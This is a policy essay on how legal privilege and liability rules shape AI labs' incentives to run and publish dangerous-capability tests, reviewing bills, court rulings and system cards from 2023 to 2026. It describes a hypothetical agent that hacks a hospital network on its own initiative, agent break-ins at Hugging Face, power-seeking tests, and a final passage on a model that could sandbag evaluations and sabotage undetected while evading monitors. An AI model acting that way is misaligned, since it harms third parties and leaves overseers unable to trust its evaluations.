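Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* how a company can keep legal privilege over tests in which it attacks its own models to find flaws. They recommend two sets of tests, run by different teams. One team measures performance for the business. Outside lawyers hire the other, under a letter stating that its work will help them give legal advice, and only employees who need the results for that purpose see them. They say the safest course with regulators and the public is to disclose nothing, or as little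 as possible and only in general terms. They consider such testing essential and do not advise companies to do less of it. Results could therefore disappear from public view because labs followed ordinary legal advice, without anyone acting in bad faith.

They wrote before any court had ruled directly on the question, and a later ruling has made their advice more attractive. Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, tests its products for bias under its lawyers' direction. Plaintiffs in a discrimination case, *Mobley v. Workday*, asked for the test data. Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, refused in May 2026 to order the company to produce it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attribute the ruling to the lawyers' role in curating the data and using the results. Favro, in *AI Governance*,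 thinks other companies may be able to protect prompts, outputs and testing data in the same way if lawyers actually direct the work.

The best evidence of what happens when lawyers take over technical work comes from companies that have suffered a cyberattack. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, and strictly limited which employees saw the conclusions. They routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or law enforcement anything in writing, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report at all. The companies still paid for investigations, but Schwarcz and colleagues found that these practices may have made it harder for them to learn from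 the attacks.

This was common practice. Schwarcz and colleagues cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Lawyers also intervened before anything had gone wrong, which is closer to the position of a lab testing a new model. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that lawyers explicitly tried to prevent risk assessments that flagged glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red labels. Interviews can show that lawyers do this but not how often, and these lawyers mostly feared civil suits. A criminal investigation would give them a stronger motive. Under US law a company, unlike a person, cannot refuse to produce documents on the ground that they would incriminate it, so privilege is one of its few ways to withhold them.

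A lab could also avoid publishing a system card by not releasing its best model and keeping it for its own programmers and researchers. It could still test the model thoroughly and benefit from using it. The public could still be at risk, since one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. But a lab might have good reasons unrelated to the law for holding a model back, such as that the model is too dangerous to sell, so an unreleased model is weak evidence that the lab fears prosecution.

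Keeping results quiet would not protect a lab completely. Privilege covers communications but not the facts in them, so opposing lawyers can ask employees what a model can do even if those employees learned it only from a privileged report, according to Eichen and colleagues. Investigators can also ask about spoken warnings. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General asked OpenAI to name every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, however they raised it. OpenAI also had to list each document it withheld as privileged, with its date, subject, author and recipients, and an investigator would know from that list whom to question.

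Courts also refuse privilege for ordinary business work, whether or not a lawyer was involved. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs as a business document, Favro notes. Courts have also been strict about cyberattack reports. In January 2021 a federal court ordered a hacked law firm to hand over a forensic report even though the firm said it had run a separate investigation for business purposes, according to WSGR's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021). *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises two lawyers' advice that companies should assume privilege will not cover their communications with a forensic firm.

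A lab that uses a dangerous-capability test to decide whether to release a model is making a business decision, so its main test results would probably not be legally privileged. Workday could tie its tests to discrimination law, but a lab testing for hacking has no equally obvious statute to cite. A new criminal offence covering harm by AI systems would let the lab say it ran the test to check whether it was complying with the law, which would make the results easier to hide.

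A lab also cannot easily keep its tests secret and use them in its defence. Cox (2026) warns in *Your AI Prompts Arent Thinking* that a company that decides to rely on AI tests in court commits itself to letting the other side examine them. Courts have not settled how much it must reveal. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case described by the National Law Review, the people suing OpenAI had tested ChatGPT before filing. The court made them disclose the results they relied on but let them keep the rest private. If courts treated labs the same way, a lab could show a jury its most reassuring tests and withhold the others.

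Even without that rule, a lawyer has reason to prefer secrecy at the start, because a lab can waive privilege at trial if the report turns out to help, but it can never take back a published result. However, the company, not the executive, decides whether to waive privilege. It could do so to protect itself even if that exposed the person who approved the release, so a privileged report is less reassuring to an executive who fears prison.

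### A model just below the danger line

Suppose a lab's safety framework requires its strongest safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 60% of a set of simulated break-ins. A new model scores 57%, but it might reach 60% with better tools or more attempts. Any lab that uses a numerical threshold could face this problem.

| | Labs test and publish | Labs test but keep results quiet | Labs avoid knowing |
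|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab runs | A repeat with better tools and more attempts | The same repeat, commissioned by lawyers | Nothing more |
| What it writes | Both scores and the reasons for its decision | The first score; lawyers report the second orally | The first score |
| What it publishes | Both scores and the remaining doubt | "Below the threshold" | "Below the threshold" |

If a model scores 57% on a test and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 60%, a lab that expects to defend itself with its records repeats the test, because a prosecutor would ask why it had stopped there. If the second score is 64%, the lab adds the safeguards and can prove that it did. If the second score is also 57%, the prosecutor can tell the jury that the company released a model three points below its own danger threshold. The lab has a good answer, which is that it set the threshold before it knew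 the score, but the jury may still ask why it chose 60%.

Suppose lawyers commission the repeat and the score is 64%. They tell the head of safety in a meeting, and the head of safety asks the engineers to tighten the filters without explaining why. This makes the public somewhat safer, but the engineers have not seen the transcripts that show how the model got in, so they may tighten the wrong filter. The card is also now misleading, and if the second score became public, an attorney general could add deception to the complaint.

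A lab that avoids finding out what its model can do would publish the same three words but leave its filters unchanged. Readers couldn't tell the two labs apart from their model cards, though they might get a hint from safeguards stricter than the rating required, an outside evaluator's score or a former employee.

### What evidence could decide

- Does a lab that skipped a test face as heavy a penalty as one that ran it and released the model anyway? If skipping is much cheaper, avoiding knowledge makes legal sense. Statutes and prosecutors' charging decisions can show which it is.
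- Will courts treat dangerous-capability tests as legal advice when a lab also uses them to decide on a release? More rulings like the one for Workday would make it easier to test in private.
- As legal threats grew between 2023 and 2026, did labs report fewer tests or less detail for comparable models, and did the timing fit the threats better than it fits competition or secrecy about attack methods?
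- After their agents broke into outside systems, did labs run fewer hacking tests, or run them in better-sealed environments? Did they publish more about what had happened, or less?
- When Meta's internal research became evidence against it, did the company end the research, restrict who could see it, or carry on as before?
- Can outside evaluators get enough access, early enough, to find what a lab has missed or left out, and are they free to publish it?
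- Have customers, insurers or employees ever made a lab pay for weak testing, and would they notice if it dropped a test that it had never announced?

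## How the fault standard changes the incentive to know

Ignorance protects a lab under some legal rules but not others. Suppose a lab sells an AI agent for office work and has never tested whether the agent can hack. A customer asks the agent to compare waiting times at local hospitals. One hospital does not publish its figures, so the agent breaks into its network to look for them and disables the patient records system. Nobody at the lab or the customer's office told the agent to break in.

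Senator Josh Hawley described a similar case at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He said that if a company recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Current federal law probably would not hold them criminally responsible.

### The hacking law as it stands

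Johnson writes that a person who broke into the hospital's network would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that anyone who took the reports on the Hugging Face break-in and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" would have something like a criminal indictment. But the law does not allow that replacement, because a company answers for crimes its employees commit on the job, and an agent is not an employee. A prosecutor would have to find a person at the lab who knew about the break-in and the facts that made it unauthorised, and in the hospital case there is no such person. The act does cover reckless damage, but only by someone who got into the computer intentionally.

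The lab would probably escape conviction even if it had tested the agent, found that it could hack, and released it with a filter that failed. The test report would prove that the lab knew the agent could hack, but not that the lab knew the agent was inside the hospital's network. In the worked example, the penalty for harm after a positive test (K) and the penalty for harm when the lab ran no test (U) are then both zero. The hacking law therefore doesn't discourage testing, but the lab needs some other reason to spend an average of $2.5 million on the test and the fix.

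That could change if courts accepted Elimu Kajunju's argument that, after several incidents, a lab can no longer claim to have acted unknowingly in the next one. The effect on testing would depend on what knowledge was enough for a conviction. If news of other labs' break-ins were enough, a lab would gain nothing by not testing, because it cannot avoid the news. If prosecutors also needed the lab's own results for the agent in question, testing would supply the missing evidence. As in the original worked example, a lab that looked only at costs would then not test.

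Courts might well end up somewhere between the two. Using the earlier numbers, public knowledge would have to count for nearly half as much as a lab's own results before a lab with no other reason to test would do so. Each disclosed incident brings that point closer because it adds to what all labs know, including those that haven't tested.

Mihailis Diamantis has suggested a more direct fix, which Slabe describes. The law should treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Slabe objects that the quality of a lab's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. That might be unfair to a careful lab, but it would also remove much of the reason to fear a report about safeguards. The rule could still discourage testing, because courts would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, and the best record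 of that pattern may be the logs of the lab's own tests.

The Justice Department could also protect test results through its own policy. Leonard Bailey, the former department official who would not bring a charge under the current act, helped develop the policies that discouraged prosecutors from charging security researchers who probe other people's systems in good faith. A similar policy for labs' test reports would not need a vote in Congress, though a later attorney general could withdraw it.

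### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the hacking law through an AI Agent Accountability Act. Press accounts disagreed about whether they had introduced the bill. Graham wrote on 1 October that they had. A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to do so. Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced", under a headline about making developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time".

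The accounts also disagree about the fault standard, which matters more for testing. Roll Call reported that before the hearing Hawley described a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design. The most detailed account of the terms is 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports. In that version, a developer commits an offence if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking.

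These two versions would give labs opposite incentives to test. If the bill requires recklessness, a lab with no test report has a defence unless the court finds wilful blindness. If the standard is "should have known", that lab has to explain why it did not test. News reports are not a reliable guide to which version is in the bill, so its effect on testing will be uncertain until the official wording settles which standard applies.

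If 葉's account is right, the bill would close the gap in the hospital case. The prosecutor would need to prove only that the lab should have known its agent could hack, not that anyone knew about this break-in. A frontier lab that advertises its models' coding skill could hardly deny that. The trial would be decided on the safeguards, and a lab that had tested its own would have much more evidence to show the jury than one that had copied a rival's filter without testing it.

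The prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were inadequate, and that burden also helps a lab that didn't test. If juries would convict such a lab in four cases out of ten, its expected penalty falls from $1 billion to $400 million, and not testing costs $4 million on average. Testing costs between $2.5 million, if juries always accept the fix, and $4.5 million, if they never do. Not testing is then cheaper only if juries convict more than three-quarters of the labs that tested and fixed the problem. Juries would have to be far harder on labs with a test report than on labs without one, which is what critics of liability fear.

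葉 describes two other provisions that could affect testing. State attorneys general, as well as the Justice Department, could bring charges, so labs could not rely on the FBI director's narrow view of whom to pursue. And an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A lab that runs its own agents in a test is presumably their operator as well as their developer. If a later test went wrong, prosecutors could therefore use the lab's records of earlier escapes as evidence that it knew, although they could also charge it as a developer without proving that knowledge.

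Murphy said that executives could go to prison. In the earlier example, an executive's own legal risk favours testing once the executive of an untested lab would face a 20% chance of conviction after an attack. Even a 40% chance would be double that threshold.

### What a lab "should have known" without a settled test

To decide what a lab should have known, a jury has to imagine what test a reasonable lab would have run and what that test would have found. Both are hard because the industry has no settled standard for hacking tests, so labs have to choose which tools to give the agent, how many attempts to allow and how long to let it work.

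Suppose the lab had tested its office agent by giving it ten attempts at each of forty simulated break-ins, and every attempt had failed. After the attack on the hospital, an expert for the prosecution gives the agent a thousand attempts and better tools, and it succeeds. The lab's lawyers reply that its competitors also stopped at ten. The prosecutor answers that customers were running the agent thousands of times a day, so a rare success was bound to happen. Both arguments are reasonable, and the lab could not have known beforehand which one a jury would accept.

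A cautious lab would respond to a "should have known" standard by matching its competitors and keeping the promises in its own safety framework. It has less reason to go further. Inventing a harder test would teach the lab more about its model, but it would also prove that such a test was possible, and the lab may have to explain why it didn't use it on earlier models. The standard can therefore bring the worst labs up to the industry's usual practice while doing little to improve that practice.

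Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, criticised a similar weakness in a state bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Under that bill, a developer could qualify for an exemption by reasonably ruling out certain hazardous capabilities in its model, such as the ability to substantially help with a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If the developer's conclusion was reasonable and made in good faith but turned out to be wrong, it would not have broken the law. Weil objected that public safety would then depend heavily on judging whether a lab's conclusion had been reasonable. Weil added that it would be extremely hard to prove that a lab's precautions fell short if nobody had thought of a better safety strategy at the time.

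Suppose the lab in the worked example could also run a weak test that costs $100,000 and catches only half of the dangerous models. The test finds a danger 10% of the time, and the fix then costs $10 million, so the test and the fix cost $1.1 million on average. The thorough test and its fix cost $2.5 million on average. If the law excuses both a lab that fixed what it found and a lab whose weak test honestly found nothing, the lab saves an average of $1.4 million by choosing the weak test.

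The public does worse with the weak test, which leaves a 0.6% chance of harm, compared with 0.2% for the thorough test. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the weak test costs society $7.1 million in all, and the thorough one $4.5 million. The lab has chosen to know just enough to qualify for the excuse, which is harder to criticise afterwards than complete ignorance.

### Strict liability

Weil's remedy is strict liability, which would not excuse a reasonable mistake, so the penalties K and U are both $1 billion. Not testing then costs the lab $10 million on average, the weak test $7.1 million and the thorough test $4.5 million. The lab's costs are the same as society's, so the thorough test is the least expensive option for both, and the lab chooses it.

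This depends on the lab being able to do something about a bad result. If the $10 million fix reduced a dangerous model's chance of causing harm only from 5% to 4%, testing and fixing would cost $10.5 million, and the lab would be better off not testing. The example leaves out another choice a real lab would have, which is to hold the model back. Weil wants labs to consider this, but a lab racing its rivals may not.

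Recent proposals for strict liability are civil. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A lab could not defend itself by arguing that its AI model had acted on its own. Disruption of one hospital's records system might or might not be significant enough to qualify. LaCasse reports that Ohm proposed strict liability for serious physical injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident, which would cover the hospital case only if patients were seriously injured or killed.

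The institute's bill would also leave negligence and product-liability claims in place. A test report could still help a plaintiff win those claims, so knowing the results would still carry some legal risk. In the example, though, the penalty after a positive test would have to reach 3.75 times the penalty without a test before a lab was better off not testing.

Strict criminal liability is unlikely in the United States. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined it to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Slabe also thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. So the $1 billion in this calculation is best read as damages, and the executives would not go to prison.

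Slabe does accept strict liability for smaller regulatory wrongs, such as releasing a model without a required audit. The same approach could work for skipped tests. In the example, an untested model does harm 1% of the time, so a guaranteed $5 million fine for skipping the test would deter a lab as much as a $500 million penalty after an attack. That fine would be enough to make the lab run the test even if a positive result exposed it to the full criminal penalty. But regulators would have to specify the test, and a lab could meet a badly written requirement with a weak test.

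### A defence for reasonable precautions

Slabe's own proposal is a failure-to-prevent offence, which combines automatic liability for harm with a defence for careful labs. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover tests that went wrong. The prosecutor would not have to prove what anyone at the lab knew. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

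The legal model for this approach is a 2023 British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit. The organisation must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud in order to avoid conviction. Slabe argues that the company should bear the burden of proof because it holds the evidence.

In the hospital case, the lab that didn't test would have to persuade a jury that its precautions were reasonable even though it had never measured the danger, and it would probably fail. If it always fails, and a lab that tested and fixed the problem always succeeds, U is $1 billion and K is zero. Not testing then costs $10 million, and testing costs $2.5 million. The table compares this result with the other rules.

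| Rule | No test | Weak test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking law as it stands | 0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Penalty only if the lab's own test found the danger | 0 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Penalty for not testing, with an excuse for reasonable mistakes | 10 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Strict liability | 10 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Slabe's offence, if juries accept the fix but not the weak test | 10 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Slabe's offence, if juries never accept the defence | 10 | 7.1 | 4.5 |

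*Average cost to the lab in millions of dollars, using the invented numbers of the worked example.*

The result for Slabe's offence is less reliable than it looks, because a jury would judge the precautions after they had failed. The lab thought its filter was good enough in March, but the jury in November knows about the hospital and may find it hard to believe that a reasonable company could have missed the flaw. If half of all juries rejected a good defence for this reason, testing would cost $3.5 million. If they all did, it would cost $4.5 million, and the offence would work like strict liability.

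So hindsight reduces the reward for testing without reducing the expected cost of not testing. It would be a worse problem if too few labs that skipped testing were convicted. Slabe expects offences like this one to produce few convictions, because the bar for convicting a company is high, and hopes they will work by changing the industry's habits. If a lab that hadn't tested had only a one-in-five chance of conviction after an attack, not testing would cost it $2 million on average, which is less than testing costs even when the defence always succeeds. The threat would still give a lab that had other reasons to test one more, but it would not be enough by itself.

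The reversed burden of proof does help with the unsettled standard. Under "should have known", a prosecutor has to prove that the lab's testing was inadequate, so doubt about the right test helps the lab. Slabe's offence shifts that burden to the lab, so a lab that feared a jury might reject its weak test would have reason to run a better one. In the example, the thorough test becomes the cheaper choice once juries reject the weak test more than 28% of the time.

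Slabe's offence applies to companies and would not send an executive to prison. It would therefore avoid the gap between the company's interest and the executive's, but it would also lack the personal threat that Murphy wants. A lab could also prepare its whole defence in private, since it would need its test results at trial but would not have to publish them before then.

### Shields that depend on publication

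OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have rewarded publication directly. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026, and Cutinello described it in The Daily Line as an OpenAI initiative. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a summary of its test results with the model. The bill did not specify whether this protection covered prosecutions as well as lawsuits. In either case, a state law could not stop a federal prosecution.

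The protection would probably not apply to the hospital case, because it covered only critical harms, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A lab might therefore be protected if its agent disabled hundreds of hospitals, but would face the ordinary law if it disabled only one.

For harms that large, the bill would have given labs a reason both to test and to publish. But they could have met its conditions without learning much. Each lab would have written its own protocol, described its tests in a "high-level summary" and redacted what it thought appropriate. It could have skipped both the protocol and the report if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This exception could have rewarded labs for not testing. Hacking scores can jump from one model to the next, as OpenAI's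 did in 2025, but a lab that had not repeated the test might honestly have foreseen no material difference.

A lab could also qualify by letting a federal agency evaluate its models and release information about those already on the market. A lab would have found it harder to meet this condition with a thin report, since the agency would have done its own testing.

Weil told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that the bill offered almost total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that intent or recklessness was an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities, where fault typically does not matter. It is also the standard under which a test report is most likely to be used against the lab. A lab that found a serious risk and released the model with a doubtful fix could lose its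 protection because of what it knew, and its published summary would be part of the evidence.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261, which would require labs to publish safety plans and would create an incident reporting system, without the same legal shield. OpenAI told Munis that it supports transparency too. The two companies disagreed about what labs should get in return for publishing, and OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that it was willing to disclose some information in exchange for legal protection. The Illinois Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That usually means a bill has stalled.

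The Trump administration has also rejected a federal liability shield. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that labs could not warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to take over their liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said labs could slow down whenever they wanted. His remarks do not bind Congress, but they make it less likely that a lab will soon be able to get federal protection in exchange for publishing test results.

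Product-liability law could reward publication in a more limited way. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a civil bill, would let federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue AI developers for failing to warn of a danger, among other things. A lab that had described its agent's hacking ability in a system card could argue that it had warned its customers. This defense would help less against the hospital, which had never bought the agent and had no reason to read the card.

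## What labs disclosed from 2023 to 2026, and why it changed

Nobody can observe how labs respond to a criminal statute that no legislature has passed, but we can examine what they have published. In 2023 OpenAI described the dangers of its best model in a 60-page system card. In 2026 one of Anthropic's system cards ran to more than 300 pages. Between those two publications, three labs released models with a late system card or none. Serious talk of prosecution began only in 2026, so the record covers about three years before the threat and less than one year since.

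Anyone can check whether a lab published a system card for a model, how long after the model's release the card appeared, whether the card gave results of dangerous-capability tests, and whether it named outside evaluators.

### Promises without a deadline

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published its system card the same day. *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from the card on outside testing. OpenAI had given the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, early access to the model to look for power-seeking behaviour. The group tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found it ineffective at this. No law required OpenAI to run these tests or publish the results.

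The technical report that came with the card gave much less detail about how OpenAI had built the model. It left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to build it, and OpenAI gave competition and safety as the reasons. Since then, labs have broadly continued to disclose far more about what a model can do than about how they made it.

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including whatever results of dangerous-capability tests they could responsibly disclose. The promise covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available, such as GPT-4.

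Sixteen companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework and disclose how it was implementing it, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing their models. Neither set of promises included a deadline for publishing a card or a penalty for not publishing one.

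OpenAI launched GPT-4o about a week before the Seoul summit but did not publish its system card until August. The *GPT-4o System Card* was a full one, with assessments of dangerous capabilities by outside evaluators. OpenAI published on time again with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* covers dangerous capabilities and outside red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

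### The lapses of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. It published one weeks later, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). Google had described the first release as experimental, but that was a weak reason for the delay because an experimental model can help a hacker as much as a finished one.

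The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke the Seoul promises. It is hard to call a three-week delay a breach of a promise that had no deadline. But the commitments were meant to let outsiders see how a lab had handled the risks of a frontier model, and outsiders could not see this during those three weeks.

In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. This was reasonable as a judgment about risk. Two days later OpenAI released a more capable model, o3, with a card, and if o3 could not do something dangerous, GPT-4.1 probably couldn't either. It was less reasonable as a reading of the White House promise, which arguably covered any later model more powerful than the original GPT-4. It also meant that a lab could choose which models needed a card by deciding which ones counted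 as frontier models.

xAI had no such excuse in July, when it launched Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. It published no card until late August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said in the meantime that xAI had run dangerous-capability tests, and the eventual card did report some. This is the clearest case in the record of a lab that tested a model and kept the results to itself, if only for six weeks.

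Fear of prosecution can't explain any of this. Florida's attorney general opened the criminal investigation of OpenAI nine months after Grok 4 came out, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened a year after the release. Fear of criticism did have some effect. OpenAI opened a public website for its safety results in May 2025 after growing complaints about its testing, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches AI safety hub*. But the site covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and false statements. Readers still needed a model's card to find out whether it could help make a pathogen.

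### Changes to the safety frameworks

A lab's framework determines which dangers it regularly tests for, so changing the framework can shorten a system card without anyone deciding to hide a result. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1. It stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger and chose to address it through its rules for users instead. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI said so publicly.

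Google made the opposite choice on persuasion. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, according to the contents list, more than to hacking or to biological and other weapons. The two companies had much the same legal exposure, so a likelier explanation than legal risk is that they disagreed about how much the danger matters and how best to control it.

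Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, dropping an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little while its competitors carried on. In return, it promised to disclose more through regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. The trade is a little uncomfortable, because Anthropic now tells readers more about risks that it is also freer to take. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that the roadmap has no goal for alignment, the work of making a model's aims match what its developers intend.

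Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further changes to the policy, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons, and changed rules on redaction. The company also listed its own doubts, among them that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. A company whose lawyers wanted to keep awkward knowledge off the record would have left those doubts out.

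The thresholds deserve more suspicion than the redactions, because a lab can publish every score and still avoid an awkward conclusion by being vague about which score would require it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that results on the biology tests improved but Anthropic did not make clear how much higher they would have to go to cross the threshold. He agrees that the model had probably not crossed it, but disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

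### Three years of the Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to put numbers on the labs' openness. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, which range from how a company builds a model to how people use it, as Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains. (HAI is the university's institute for human-centred AI.)

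| Edition | Companies | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators; companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | New indicators and a higher bar for some old ones |

The 2023 scores ran from 12 to 54. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies again six months later on the same indicators, but this time the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts they had never published. Part of the rise in scores therefore reflects companies answering questions that nobody had asked them before. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, so newcomers explain little of the rise. Among those eight, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

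The average then fell by 18 points, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents as a reversal of the earlier progress. The two averages are hard to compare because, according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index added indicators to reflect changes in the industry, toughened the requirements for several old ones, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points.

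Still, some of the fall was probably real. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, 11 points more than the average fell. Harder questions could explain that gap only if they lowered Meta's score much more than other companies' scores. The researchers concluded that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives. That fits the scores up to 2025, but no one had yet tried a strong industry-wide incentive, such as the prospect of prison, so the scores can't show how companies would react to one.

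The index also measures disclosure about dangerous capabilities only roughly. Its indicators include what a developer pays its data labelers, and companies did worst on training data and computing power. A lab that kept its data secret for commercial reasons could score badly even if it published every hacking test it ran. The 2025 drop still matters here because it came before Florida opened its criminal investigation.

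### The cards of 2026

Since then, cards have become longer, and labs have published them more promptly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June 2026 card, gives the card's length as 319 pages. The part on dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins on page 71, so the material before it is longer than the whole GPT-4 card.

| Model | Released | System card | Dangerous-capability results |
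|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Same day | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About three months later | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Same day | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About three weeks later | Sparse at first |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Six weeks later | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Same day | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Same month | Yes |
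| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Within two days | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Same day | Yes |

Google's improvement is the most striking. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced on 30 September that the model was coming soon. On 13 October, in a second post also called *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu announced its release to developers, businesses and consumers. Google published an account of its safety work the same day. The full report runs to more than ninety pages and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Eighteen months earlier, Google had been late to publish a card that an expert called meagre.

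OpenAI and Anthropic also continued to use outside evaluators. The Astra card lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and Anthropic's November card has sections on findings from METR and the UK institute.

The length and punctuality of disclosures are easy to measure, but a lab that feared prosecution would cut unfavourable results first. Anthropic released its new models on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card described an exercise in which experts had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 people whose problem involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders thought it would take 15 working days to reproduce the experts' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model,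 Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of its ideas. If somebody later misused the model, a prosecutor would quote the evidence that it had helped the experts, and the defence would quote its shortcomings.

OpenAI made more awkward disclosures in September, when it released Astra two months after the Hugging Face break-in. It said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Labs monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected. OpenAI thus came close to admitting that a low score on a dangerous-capability test no longer proves that a model lacks the capability.

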